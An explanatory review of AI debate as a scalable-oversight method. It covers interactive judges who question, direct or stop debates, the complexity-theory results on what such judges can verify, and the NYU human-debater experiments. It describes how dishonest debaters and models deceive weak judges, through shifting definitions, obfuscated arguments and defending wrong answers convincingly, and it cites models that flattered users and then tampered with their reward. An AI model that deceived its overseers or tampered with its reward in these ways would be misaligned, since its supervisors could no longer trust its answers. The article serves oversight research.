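# Interactive judges in AI debate: questioning the debaters and deciding when to stop

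## What an interactive judge can do

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks one. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Many experiments use a static judge, who reads the transcript only after the debate ends and then rules. An interactive judge speaks to the debaters during the debate, controls how long it lasts, or both. Intuitively, an interactive judge should do better, since they can at least ask about whatever is confusing. Experiments vary a lot in what they let an interactive judge do.

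### Why researchers study weak judges

Companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score or rank a model's answers and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. Once the raters can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, training rewards whatever sounds right, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in the New York University study *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Scalable oversight is the usual name for the problem of giving accurate feedback beyond that point. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues add a reason to worry about small errors in the feedback, citing experiments in which models that had learned to flatter users went on to tamper with their own reward.

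To score a judge, the experimenter has to know the right answer, so the question can't be one that nobody can check. But the experimenter can choose a judge who is weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues had smaller language models judge the arguments of a larger one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed non-experts and weaker models arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known technical subjects such as mirror life.

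The easier option is to give the debaters a source of information that the judge cannot see, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested in *AI safety via debate*. The debaters then know more than the judge but don't have to reason better. Researchers now call this information asymmetry. It is an imperfect stand-in for better reasoning, because a system that reasons better than its judge may be harder to supervise than one that has only read a document the judge hasn't.

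### Debate and consultancy

The 2018 paper also introduced the debate proposal. In this zero-sum game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. Then a human judge looks at the whole exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the objection would rule for Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge feels ready to decide, until one side has no further statement that would change the judge's mind or the debate reaches its limit.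 The game relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, an agent's best strategy is to tell the truth, because its opponent will expose any lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

In the proposal, the agents pick their own answers and may pick the same one. Most later experiments instead assign the correct answer to an honest debater and an incorrect one to a dishonest debater, so the experimenter can count how often the judge chooses correctly. These labels describe only the assignment, so an honest debater can still misread or overstate the evidence. A round consists of one turn by each debater, and in interactive designs the judge's turn follows.

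AI researchers also use "debate" in another sense, which causes some confusion. In multi-agent debate, several models try to improve their own answers by discussing a problem and then voting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from judge-mediated debate, where the participants have to persuade a judge who makes the decision.

Researchers test whether having an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, a protocol that Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge can't know in advance when. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst-case version of ordinary human feedback, in which a person relies on one unreliable expert and nobody else is there to object. The even odds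 also give the judge the same starting point as in a debate.

Consultancy is a rather weak baseline, though. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) takes up a criticism that Kenton and colleagues had already made of their own baseline. The criticism is that a judge in consultancy hears only one side, which is the wrong one half the time, so a win for debate mostly shows that it is better to hear both sides.

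### The usual test: a story the judge cannot read

Much of the evidence on interactive judging comes from one reading-comprehension dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long English texts, which average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Freelance writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, read a whole text and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers.

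Two groups of annotators then checked the questions. One group read the text without a time limit. The other had 40 seconds to skim it or search for a keyword, and 5 more to choose an answer. If most of the hurried annotators got a question wrong and the unhurried ones got it right, Pang and colleagues put it in the HARD subset, which holds about half the dataset. One HARD question asks why some characters have such a limited vocabulary. Its four answer options all sound plausible to someone who hasn't read the story: the characters haven't been alive long enough to learn much English, they are meeting concepts they never came across in the lab, they aren't clever enough for a full language, or they keep mixing English up with their own language.

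Debate researchers mostly use the HARD questions about science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain texts. They cut the four answer options to two, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and what the debaters write. Fiction works well because general knowledge is almost no help in answering questions about an invented plot. That assumption is safer for human judges than for models, which may have seen the story in their training data.

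Under this arrangement, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would never find out. Irving and colleagues had seen the general problem. Agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads, for example, if nobody shows the coin. Their agents may reveal small pieces of material that is too large to show the judge, but debate works only if the agents can't lie about those pieces.

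The story experiments solve this with verified quotes. A debater marks a passage as a quotation, and software checks whether it matches the source text word for word. The New York University interface shows such passages in yellow. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses a tool that labels every quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge is instructed to trust only the verified ones. Both studies also limit the length of each turn, because the debaters could otherwise paste in so much of the story that the judge would hardly need the debaters.

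Verifying a quote confirms only that its wording is accurate. A debater can still quote a character who turns out to be mistaken, or end the quote one sentence before the passage changes its meaning. A static judge relies on the other debater to notice this, while an interactive judge can ask what comes next in the passage.

### Four powers

Every judge rules on the debate, but an interactive judge can also do one or more of three other things, which are asking questions, directing the argument, and ending the debate.

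By asking questions, the judge can learn facts that neither debater chose to mention. In the interactive debates of Khan and colleagues, the judge can request a clarification, single out a sub-problem, or address one debater in particular. These questions are public, since both debaters read them in the transcript, whereas a private question would reach only the debater addressed. In cross-examination, the judge asks one debater a series of questions, each building on earlier answers, to expose a contradiction or an omission. This takes several turns, so a judge limited to two comments in the whole debate can do little of it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a model's answers can steer which questions come next, so asking questions also gives the model some influence over the judge.

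Directing means setting the terms of the argument. The judge might impose a burden of proof by announcing that one side will lose a point unless it supports that point with a quote. The judge might also demand evidence from a particular part of the story, or announce a credence, the probability the judge currently gives to an answer. Asking and directing overlap in practice, since "can you quote that?" does both. Announcing a credence is the clearest case of directing because it requests nothing. A debater whose answer is at 20%, whether honest or dishonest, learns that the last argument failed and that it should try another.

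The experimenter, the debaters or the judge can decide when a debate ends. An experimenter does this by setting the number of rounds beforehand. In some of the New York University pilots, the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. A judge who decides can continue the debate while something remains unclear, but can also stop it before an honest debater has replied. Experimenters can discourage extra rounds with a turn penalty, which lowers the judge's score for each one.

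A judge can decide when to stop a debate without saying anything to the debaters. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) had a model judge read the debate so far and return "Positive", "Negative" or "Continue". Debates lasted between two and five rounds, and if the judge had not picked a winner by the end of the fifth, the side defending the official answer won. The debates were meant to rank models, not to test oversight.

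A judge can rule by picking an answer or by giving a probability for each one. The judge who rules doesn't have to be the one who asked the questions. In the static consultancies of Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo questions the consultant, and a human who took no part reads the exchange and decides. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) separates ruling from deciding when to stop, in cooperative multi-agent debate. In one variant, the debate has a fixed length and a moderator model only picks the final answer. In others, the moderator only decides when to stop, and a majority vote or a separate judge model picks the answer.

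### How the designs combine them

In the 2018 proposal, the judge only reads the debate and rules on it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) calls this human a "passive judge". The New York University judges had all four powers, and Michael and colleagues list judge interaction as one of their deliberate departures from the original. They wanted debaters to understand what the judge believed, and consultancy to be a stronger and more realistic baseline for debate.

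Other designs fall in between. Khan and colleagues ran a static and an interactive version of debate, each lasting three rounds regardless of the judge's view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) also fixed the length at three rounds and let human judges question either debater. Its debates involved no hidden story and concerned factual claims about COVID-19, on which the judges already held views.

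| Design | Judge | Asks questions | Directs the argument | Ends the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, original proposal | Human | No | No | No: statement limit or resignation |
| Michael and colleagues | Human | Yes | Yes, with credences on view | Yes, with a turn penalty |
| Khan and colleagues, static debate | Human or model | No | No | No: three rounds |
| Khan and colleagues, interactive debate | Human or model | Yes, in two comments | Only through those comments | No: three rounds |
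| Kenton and colleagues, debate | Model | No | No | No: three rounds by default |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | Human | Yes | Only through comments | No: three rounds |
| Cao and Zhao | Model | No | No | Yes, within two to five rounds |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | Human or model | No | No | No: three rounds |

### Why "does interaction help?" is several questions

A designer can switch each of the three powers on or off, which makes eight possible designs, and the table covers only four. Someone who asks whether interaction helps might want to know whether questions bring out evidence that would otherwise stay hidden, whether announced credences sharpen the arguments or mainly help a liar tailor them to the judge, or whether judges can tell when they have heard enough. One power could easily help while another hurts. If good questions raised a judge's accuracy by exactly as much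 as stopping too early lowered it, an experiment that granted both powers together would find no effect, and its readers might conclude that neither power matters.

Comparing studies doesn't solve this problem. Before the New York University experiment, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had tried debates of one and two turns on QuALITY questions. Michael and colleagues list three main ways their own experiment differed: the debates had no fixed length, the judges could question the debaters, and the judges never saw the story, whereas Parrish's judges had 90 seconds with the full text. Any of these differences could explain a gap between the two sets of results.

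Comparing debate with consultancy can mislead in a similar way. In the studies by Kenton and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, the judge questions the consultant but only reads the debate. Moving from consultancy to debate therefore adds an opponent and removes the judge's questions. This is a reasonable way to compare two whole protocols, but it can't isolate the effect of the questions.

A proper test needs two conditions that differ only in one of the judge's powers, with the same debaters, questions, number of rounds and amount of text. The static and interactive debates of Khan and colleagues come close, although the judge's comments in the interactive debates both ask questions and direct the debaters. Khan and colleagues also limited debaters to 150 words per argument and consultants to 300, so that debate and consultancy could each give the judge at most 900 words over three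 rounds.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a similar pair of protocols for a single expert. In the one they call Propaganda, the judge hears one argument for one side. In their version of Consultancy, the judge can also talk to the expert. Even comparing these two doesn't quite isolate the effect of the judge's questions, because the conversation also adds turns.

The comparison also depends on what counts as help. Most studies report judge accuracy, the share of rulings that are correct. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that a judge who simply believed whatever a mostly truthful model chose to argue would score very well while supervising nothing. They propose measuring how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth:

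agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the agent's answer when the agent argues for the true answer, and *p*(false) is the same probability when it argues for the false one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A positive difference means the agent does better by arguing for the true answer. When two identical debaters write simultaneously, this measure is equivalent to scoring the judge's own beliefs, because the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater we consider. In consultancy the two measures can differ, so the choice between them matters most when a judge is questioning a single expert.

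## What questioning adds in theory

Complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve or check them, has exact results on what a weak checker can learn by questioning a much stronger party. Some are rather discouraging for interactive judges. Questioning can be far more powerful than reading, but the gain depends on whether the stronger party can predict the questions and on who hears them.

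### Questions the prover can't predict

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power claims that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. A verifier with much less power exchanges messages with the prover and then accepts or rejects the claim. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier, and a lying one must fail except with small probability. The verifier works in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

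The benchmark for questioning is a written proof. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a proof that such a verifier can read and check. "Can these 300 exams fit into ten days without a clash?" is in NP, since a working timetable proves that the answer is yes. A verifier who asks predictable questions is still limited to NP, because the prover could work out the entire conversation in advance and write it down. The verifier could then check the transcript, including whether the questions are the ones they would have asked.

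Random questions change this. Suppose the prover claims that two networks of dots and lines differ, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The obvious written proof checks every relabelling, and there are 720 for six dots and more than 10^64 for fifty. Instead, the verifier can secretly flip a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which network it came from. If the networks differ, the prover can always tell. The coin must stay secret because a lying prover who saw it could answer every question correctly. Otherwise, when the networks are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy gives no clue about the coin and the prover can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of answering one question correctly and a 1/1,024 chance of answering ten.

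PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play. PSPACE includes all of NP, because a computer can try possible proofs one at a time and reuse the memory. Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that a verifier who asks random questions can check every claim in PSPACE.

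The coin flips don't always have to be secret, as they were with the two networks. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes a version called Arthur-Merlin games, in which the prover sees every coin flip as soon as it happens. This version also covers exactly the problems in PSPACE. So with a single prover, the coin flips can be public as long as the prover has to commit to each answer before the next question exists.

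### An opponent can replace the questions

Irving and colleagues showed that debate reaches PSPACE too, with a polynomial-time judge who asks no questions. They use the example of counting primes. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The debater must split the claim in two, and at least one half must be false. The debater might claim 15 primes below 50, which is right, and 11 from 50 to 99, where there are only 10. The opponent points to the false half, the debater splits that, and so on. After at most seven splits, they are arguing about a single number, such as 91, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime (91 is not, because it is 7 × 13). For all numbers of up to 100 digits, which are too many to check one by one, the same procedure would need about 333 splits.

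Which questions a judge can settle depends on the length of the debate. A judge who checks a single answer can settle NP questions. One reply from an opponent takes the judge a step up the polynomial hierarchy, and each further statement adds another step. To reach all of PSPACE, the debate has to be able to get longer as the question does. A debate fixed at three rounds therefore can't settle every PSPACE question, unless the steps of the hierarchy turn out to be the same.

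If both debaters can see everything, the judge's questions don't enlarge the class of problems that debate can decide. Feigenbaum surveys games in which a referee, who may flip coins, passes messages between two all-powerful players. When both players have perfect information, these games cover exactly PSPACE. Christos Papadimitriou had already shown that replacing the opponent with a player who makes random moves doesn't change the class either. In this theory, a clever opponent and a random questioner add the same power, so a judge who has one can't decide more problems by adding the other.

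Adding an opponent does help when the standard of correctness is human judgement. Interactive proofs apply to tasks with an exact mathematical definition, whereas human feedback is a black box that takes an output and returns a verdict. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, citing work from 1994, that the theorem about random questions is false when the computation includes a black box. Competition between two provers makes efficient checking possible again.

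Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but reading every line is impractical. If two models argue over whether the drafting is sound, they can narrow their disagreement to one step of the reasoning, and a person judges only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the contract is. This is a theoretical reason to prefer debate to questioning a lone consultant, but an opponent may not be the only solution. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) as a single-prover approach that also needs only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim.

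### Private questions

In a refereed game, the judge talks to each side separately, and neither debater sees the other's questions or replies unless the judge passes them on. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian worked out what such a judge can settle in "Making Games Short" (1997). By Feigenbaum's account, a judge with a polynomial number of rounds can settle every question in EXP, the class of questions a computer can answer in exponential time, and the side that is right wins with probability at least 2/3. The judge can't go beyond EXP, because a computer could work out who wins any such game in exponential time. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo with proving this limit.

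Private questions also make games shorter. When the judge's questions are private, one turn for each side is enough to decide any problem in PSPACE. When they are public, the known method needs more turns as the problem gets larger.

A dishonest debater might defend a timetable too long for anyone to read in full, in which the honest debater has found two entries that clash. In a public debate, the honest debater has to announce the clash, and the dishonest one can change whichever entry the judge hasn't seen yet. In private, the honest debater can tell the judge which entries to ask about, and the judge can mix them in with others. The dishonest debater then has to answer without knowing which questions are meant to expose the clash. Hidden information also means that a player may have to choose at random between several plans, as in poker, because an opponent could exploit any fixed one.

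The judges in the main experiments, such as those of Khan and colleagues, ask their questions in public, so they don't have this power. According to the theory, a judge who asks in public can settle the same class of questions as one who only reads, though asking in public may well improve the quality of the argument.

Giving each debater a separate chat window would easily fix this, but the EXP result might still not apply. Feige and Kilian's proof uses arithmetization, a technique that turns the rules of a computation into polynomials, which the judge can then test at random points. The technique needs an explicit statement of the rules, which doesn't exist for human judgement. AI oversight is mostly about questions that depend on human judgement, so the theoretical case for private questioning is weaker there than the complexity classes suggest.

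### Questioning a copy

The dishonest debater in a refereed game still remembers its answers and can keep later ones consistent with earlier ones. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed a rule that prevents this.

Their team at OpenAI had been running debates between people on tricky physics questions, and dishonest debaters kept evading refutation by shifting the meaning of a word. In a debate about melting ice, for instance, "the iceberg" could include or exclude the air bubble inside it, depending on which part of the argument was being challenged. The honest debater could explain the trick, but rarely within the few hundred characters available, and judges found the explanations hard to follow.

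Under the new rule, a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to what happened afterwards. Several copies can answer the same question without communicating, and the debater can quote their answers to the judge. This is narrower than ordinary cross-examination. A debater asks the questions, not the judge, and the judge sees only the answers a debater chooses to quote.

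Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), by arguing that three are "between 0 and 5" and two are "between 5 and 10". If challenged, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5 for the first range and 5 and 7 for the second. Each list is correct under some reading of "between", but together they count 5 twice. The honest debater therefore asks a copy of the dishonest debater whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5 before choosing which claim to challenge. If the copy says no, the second claim is false. If it says yes, the ranges overlap and the counts don't add up to the total. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

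Barnes and Christiano claimed that, in the complexity-theory version of debate, the rule raises debate's power from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP, so a yes answer to a NEXP problem has a proof that may be exponentially long.

1. The dishonest debater makes a false claim about the result of a computation with 2^n steps, where even a single intermediate state is too big for the judge to read.
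2. The honest debater can ask a copy for any single bit of any state. The copy doesn't know how the debate went, so it can't fit its answer to the current dispute. If the copies answer consistently, their answers add up to one gigantic fixed table.
3. The table supports a false result, so it must break the rules of the computation somewhere. The honest debater finds the faulty step by repeated halving, which takes about 30 rounds for a billion steps.
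4. The judge reads the few bits involved in that step. If the dishonest debater now gives different bits, the copies' answers expose the change.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give NEXP as the class for debate with cross-examination. Feigenbaum's survey includes an older, parallel result that games cover exactly NEXP when the player arguing for yes has imperfect recall and the opponent has perfect recall. A copy that has missed the later part of the debate is in much the same position as a player who has forgotten it. The two results are about different games, but their agreement is reassuring.

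Copying is easy when the debater is a model, since one can run it again on a shortened transcript. Barnes and Christiano used human debaters, so they had to improvise. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could send the debate back to the relevant round, where the opponent settled on a definition and the two replayed the rest. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could otherwise keep rewinding. They also worried that trained models would each have an incentive to be unpredictable to the opponent while coordinating with their own copies, and they suspected that the resulting game has no stable solution. More recent protocols mostly leave the rule out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists how to add counterarguments and cross-examination to prover-estimator debate as an open problem. In this newer design, one side splits a claim into parts and the other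 estimates how likely each part is to be true.

### Are these classes really different?

| Arrangement | Questions it can settle |
|---|---|
| Written proof, or one prover and predictable questions | NP |
| One prover, random questions | PSPACE |
| Two opposed debaters, judge only reads | PSPACE |
| Two opposed debaters, judge asks in public | PSPACE |
| Two opposed debaters, private questions, one turn each | PSPACE |
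| Two opposed debaters, private questions, many rounds | EXP |
| Debate with questions to earlier copies | NEXP |

NP lies inside PSPACE, PSPACE inside EXP, and EXP inside NEXP. Complexity theorists generally believe that all four differ. It seems no one has yet proved that NP differs from PSPACE, or that PSPACE differs from EXP. If PSPACE and EXP were equal, private questions would not expand the range of problems a judge can settle.

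AI systems have been proving results in this area quickly, so the situation could change. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs, hours apart, that VP differs from VNP. Whether they differ is an algebraic counterpart of the question of whether P, the class of questions a computer can answer in polynomial time, equals NP. That question is still open, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

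Theorems from the 1960s and 1970s show that a computer can solve more problems when given more time, and one of them proves that NP and NEXP, the two ends of the chain, are different. So at least one of the three steps up from a written proof is a real gain, although nobody has shown which.

### A checker who makes mistakes

All these results assume the verifier is an algorithm that performs every check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, drops this assumption. In its setup, a person questions a language model about one fixed claim. The person sometimes makes a mistake in a check, and even an honest model sometimes gives an inadequate answer. The model has no opponent, so this is closer to consultancy than to debate.

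Only checks with a known chance of catching a false claim count as evidence. Suppose a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once, and checks one at random against the records. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a correct check has at least a 1/100 chance of catching the problem, whatever the model says. Asking the model to explain the schedule may help the organiser understand it, but doesn't count as evidence because it has no known chance of exposing a clash.

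Let *q* be the highest probability with which a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by *q̄*, and one failed check ends the review with a rejection. If the person accepts only once the score reaches 1/*δ*, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most *δ*, however the model adapts its answers. For a 5% limit, the score must reach 20.

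Under this schedule, weak checks must be repeated many times. With *q* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.9, each pass divides the score by 0.991, and the organiser needs 332 passes in a row. It would be quicker to check all 100 requirements once. Stronger checks need fewer repetitions. To test whether a model has multiplied two tables of numbers correctly, the person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random string of zeros and ones, and a wrong answer passes with probability at most 1/2. With five such checks on 20-by-20 tables, the bound on false acceptance is 3.3%. Redoing the whole multiplication by an exact method gives 6.2%, because the person is more likely to slip during one long calculation. These figures depend on assumed rates of human error. Each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail, and in this example a true claim is only guaranteed to be accepted with probability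 at least 91%.

The treatment of follow-up questions is probably the most useful part for interactive judging. A dishonest expert can use its answers to lead the questioner towards the safe parts of the claim. To counter this, the questioner decides in advance how often to ask a question drawn at random from the complete list, and the other questions can follow the conversation. The expert isn't told which questions are random, so it can't behave well only on those.

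Mixing random draws with improvised questions keeps the guarantee but requires many more checks. If the organiser draws at random only a fifth of the time, the required number of passed checks rises from 332 to 1,663. The calculation gives the improvised questions no credit, because a clever enough liar might have steered all of them towards harmless points. They may still catch plenty of errors in practice, but there is no bound on how often they miss.

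In simulations, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any prescribed checks. Sonnet had the right answers to 198 difficult science questions but was told to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), though the difference could be due to chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Sonnet tried to answer correctly. Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers without a revision, compared with 25% of the right ones. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to ask about the parts that mattered.

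Even where the guarantees hold, they may come from the small checks rather than the conversation. The table-multiplication check, for example, works just as well on a finished answer with nobody to question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* leaves open whether dialogue works better than a static presentation of the same evidence, and proposes an experiment with human reviewers to find out.

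### From perfect players to real ones

The theorems about debate also assume optimal play, where each debater always finds the best available move. Irving and colleagues say their complexity results are only analogies, and they don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* notes that debate covers a smaller class if one counts only problems whose answers a polynomial-time human can verify.

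Optimal play fails when an argument is too big for either debater to understand. The dishonest debater presents a long argument with a flaw in it. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong without knowing where the flaw is, and so has to guess which half of the argument to challenge each time it is split. With one flaw and ten splits, random guesses find the flaw in about one in 1,024 debates. The same odds protected the verifier in the example of the two networks, but here they favor the dishonest debater. A judge's questions don't obviously help, because neither debater knows the answer that would settle the debate.

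*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) traces attempts to deal with this problem, known as obfuscated arguments. Doubly-efficient debate, designed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, lets an honest debater with limited computing power win, but for a narrower class of problems. Prover-estimator debate handles a broader class, as long as the problems break down into smaller ones.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that a small number of wrong rulings by the judge can produce a large error in what a model learns from them. If a judge is right 95% of the time, a model trained on its rulings may be right much less often. The paper also finds cases where adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge.

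Michael and colleagues handle the judge's limits by asking the judge for probabilities, so that a confused judge can report low confidence. At worst, the judge would then decide only debates in which one side has positively proved its case. They accept that this makes debate less powerful than in the original proposal.

Public questions can help in practice because real debates differ from the theory. An optimal honest debater raises every point that matters and explains it in a way the judge understands, so the judge has nothing left to ask. But real debaters overlook evidence, and judges sometimes lose track of the argument. A question such as "who is speaking in that quote?" can fix either problem, even when both debaters hear it. The theorems don't show how often this happens.

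## The New York University experiment with human debaters

The New York University experiment is the only one compared so far that gave its judges all four powers. Michael and colleagues put people in every role because they wanted the strongest debaters available, as stand-ins for future AI systems that would argue better than the models of 2023. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They could ask questions in both conditions, so being able to ask them does not by itself explain the gap.

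### How a session worked

With the story hidden from the judge, a debate goes through these steps:

1. The judge enters an opening credence for each answer and writes down any first thoughts.
2. The two debaters write their opening statements at the same time, so neither can respond to the other yet.
3. The judge reads both statements, enters new credences, and either ends the debate or writes comments and questions.
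4. Debater A replies, and then debater B, who can also respond to what A has just written.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the judge ends the debate. The judge's last credences are the verdict.

Each debater can write up to 750 characters per turn, of which at most 250 can be verified quotes. The judge's comments have the same 750-character limit. The stories average 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together can quote at most about 1.8% of the text in a round. A side panel lists their quotes in the order they appear in the story, which helps the judge piece the plot together.

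Both debaters could see the judge's credences. The judge saw the latest speeches only after both debaters had submitted them, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay might have given them away.

A debater's score depended on the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. The judge's score depended on the probability given to the answer the question writer had marked as correct, minus a turn penalty. Irving and colleagues had wanted judges to rule automatically against any debater caught lying, but Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because an honest debater can misread the story. Judges usually punished obvious lies anyway. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

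Consultancy worked the same way but with one expert. The consultant's limits were twice those of each debater, at 1,500 characters of text and 500 characters of quotes per turn, so that a round of consultancy could contain as much text and evidence as a round of debate.

The questions came from the HARD subset of QuALITY, with two further filters. Every annotator who had read the story without a time limit must have answered correctly, and those annotators must have marked the question as needing more than a sentence or two of context. Without the second filter, a debater could have settled some questions with a single quote. The judges started with little idea of the answers, and their opening credences were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

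Nineteen people took part, all of them university employees at the time. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. They served as both debaters and judges, but nobody judged two questions about the same story. Between February and August 2023, they completed 413 sessions. In some of these, GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters or consultant, but the judge was always a person.

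### Accuracy and length

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Bits of information per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 0.09 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 0.01 |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy has a *p*-value of 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the two protocols were equally good. This *p*-value is only slightly below the usual 0.05 threshold, and one more wrong verdict in debate would have raised it to about 0.06. The percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in debate and 25 in consultancy, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly 0 to 21 percentage points.

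The test also treats the sessions as independent, but some shared a story or question, and the same people judged repeatedly. Michael and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that allows for some judges being better than others, and the *p*-value rose slightly to 0.0487. They found little sign that the choice of story or question determined the outcome. So debate probably helped these judges, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

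Even a perfect judge would probably not have reached 100%, because some of the official answers were doubtful. After each session, debaters rated whether the official answer was right. They called it a toss-up about 10% of the time and leaned towards calling it wrong about 3% of the time. From this, Michael and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%. Judges also varied in skill. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, which means the others were right about 80% of the time.

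The last column of the table measures how far the judge moved towards the truth. It is the base-2 logarithm of the final credence in the correct answer divided by the opening credence, averaged per round. A judge who goes from 50% to 80% on the correct answer gains 0.68 bits, while one who goes from 50% to 20% loses 1.32, so confident mistakes cancel out many correct verdicts. In human consultancy, judges' losses in some sessions nearly cancelled their gains in others, leaving an average of 0.01 bits. Once the turn penalty is included, judges in every condition except human debate scored worse on average than if they had entered 50% at the start and stopped there.

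Michael and colleagues report that debates lasted 68% as many rounds as consultancies. Debaters wrote more per round than consultants did (1,319 characters against 1,004), so judges had only about 11% less to read in a debate. The difference in evidence was larger, with an average debate revealing 3.5% of the story and an average consultancy 5.8%. The researchers' explanation is that a claim becomes more believable when an opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't. Consultants have no opponent, so in the researchers' view they have to keep quoting the story to support their claims.

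Judges were also better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, meaning that their confidence was closer to their accuracy. The average gap was 0.11 in human debate and 0.17 in human consultancy. Judges were still overconfident when they felt sure. In human debates where the judge was at least 95% confident, the verdict was right 88% of the time.

### GPT-4 as debater and consultant

When GPT-4 argued, debate had no detectable advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It used less than half as many new quotes per round as human debaters did, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated its earlier quotes, compared with 3% for humans. On a five-point scale for how well debaters answered each other's arguments, judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and humans 2.5.

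GPT-4 was even worse at lying. When it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, its lies were easy to recognise, and judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for dishonest human consultants. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time, because it never quite removed their doubts.

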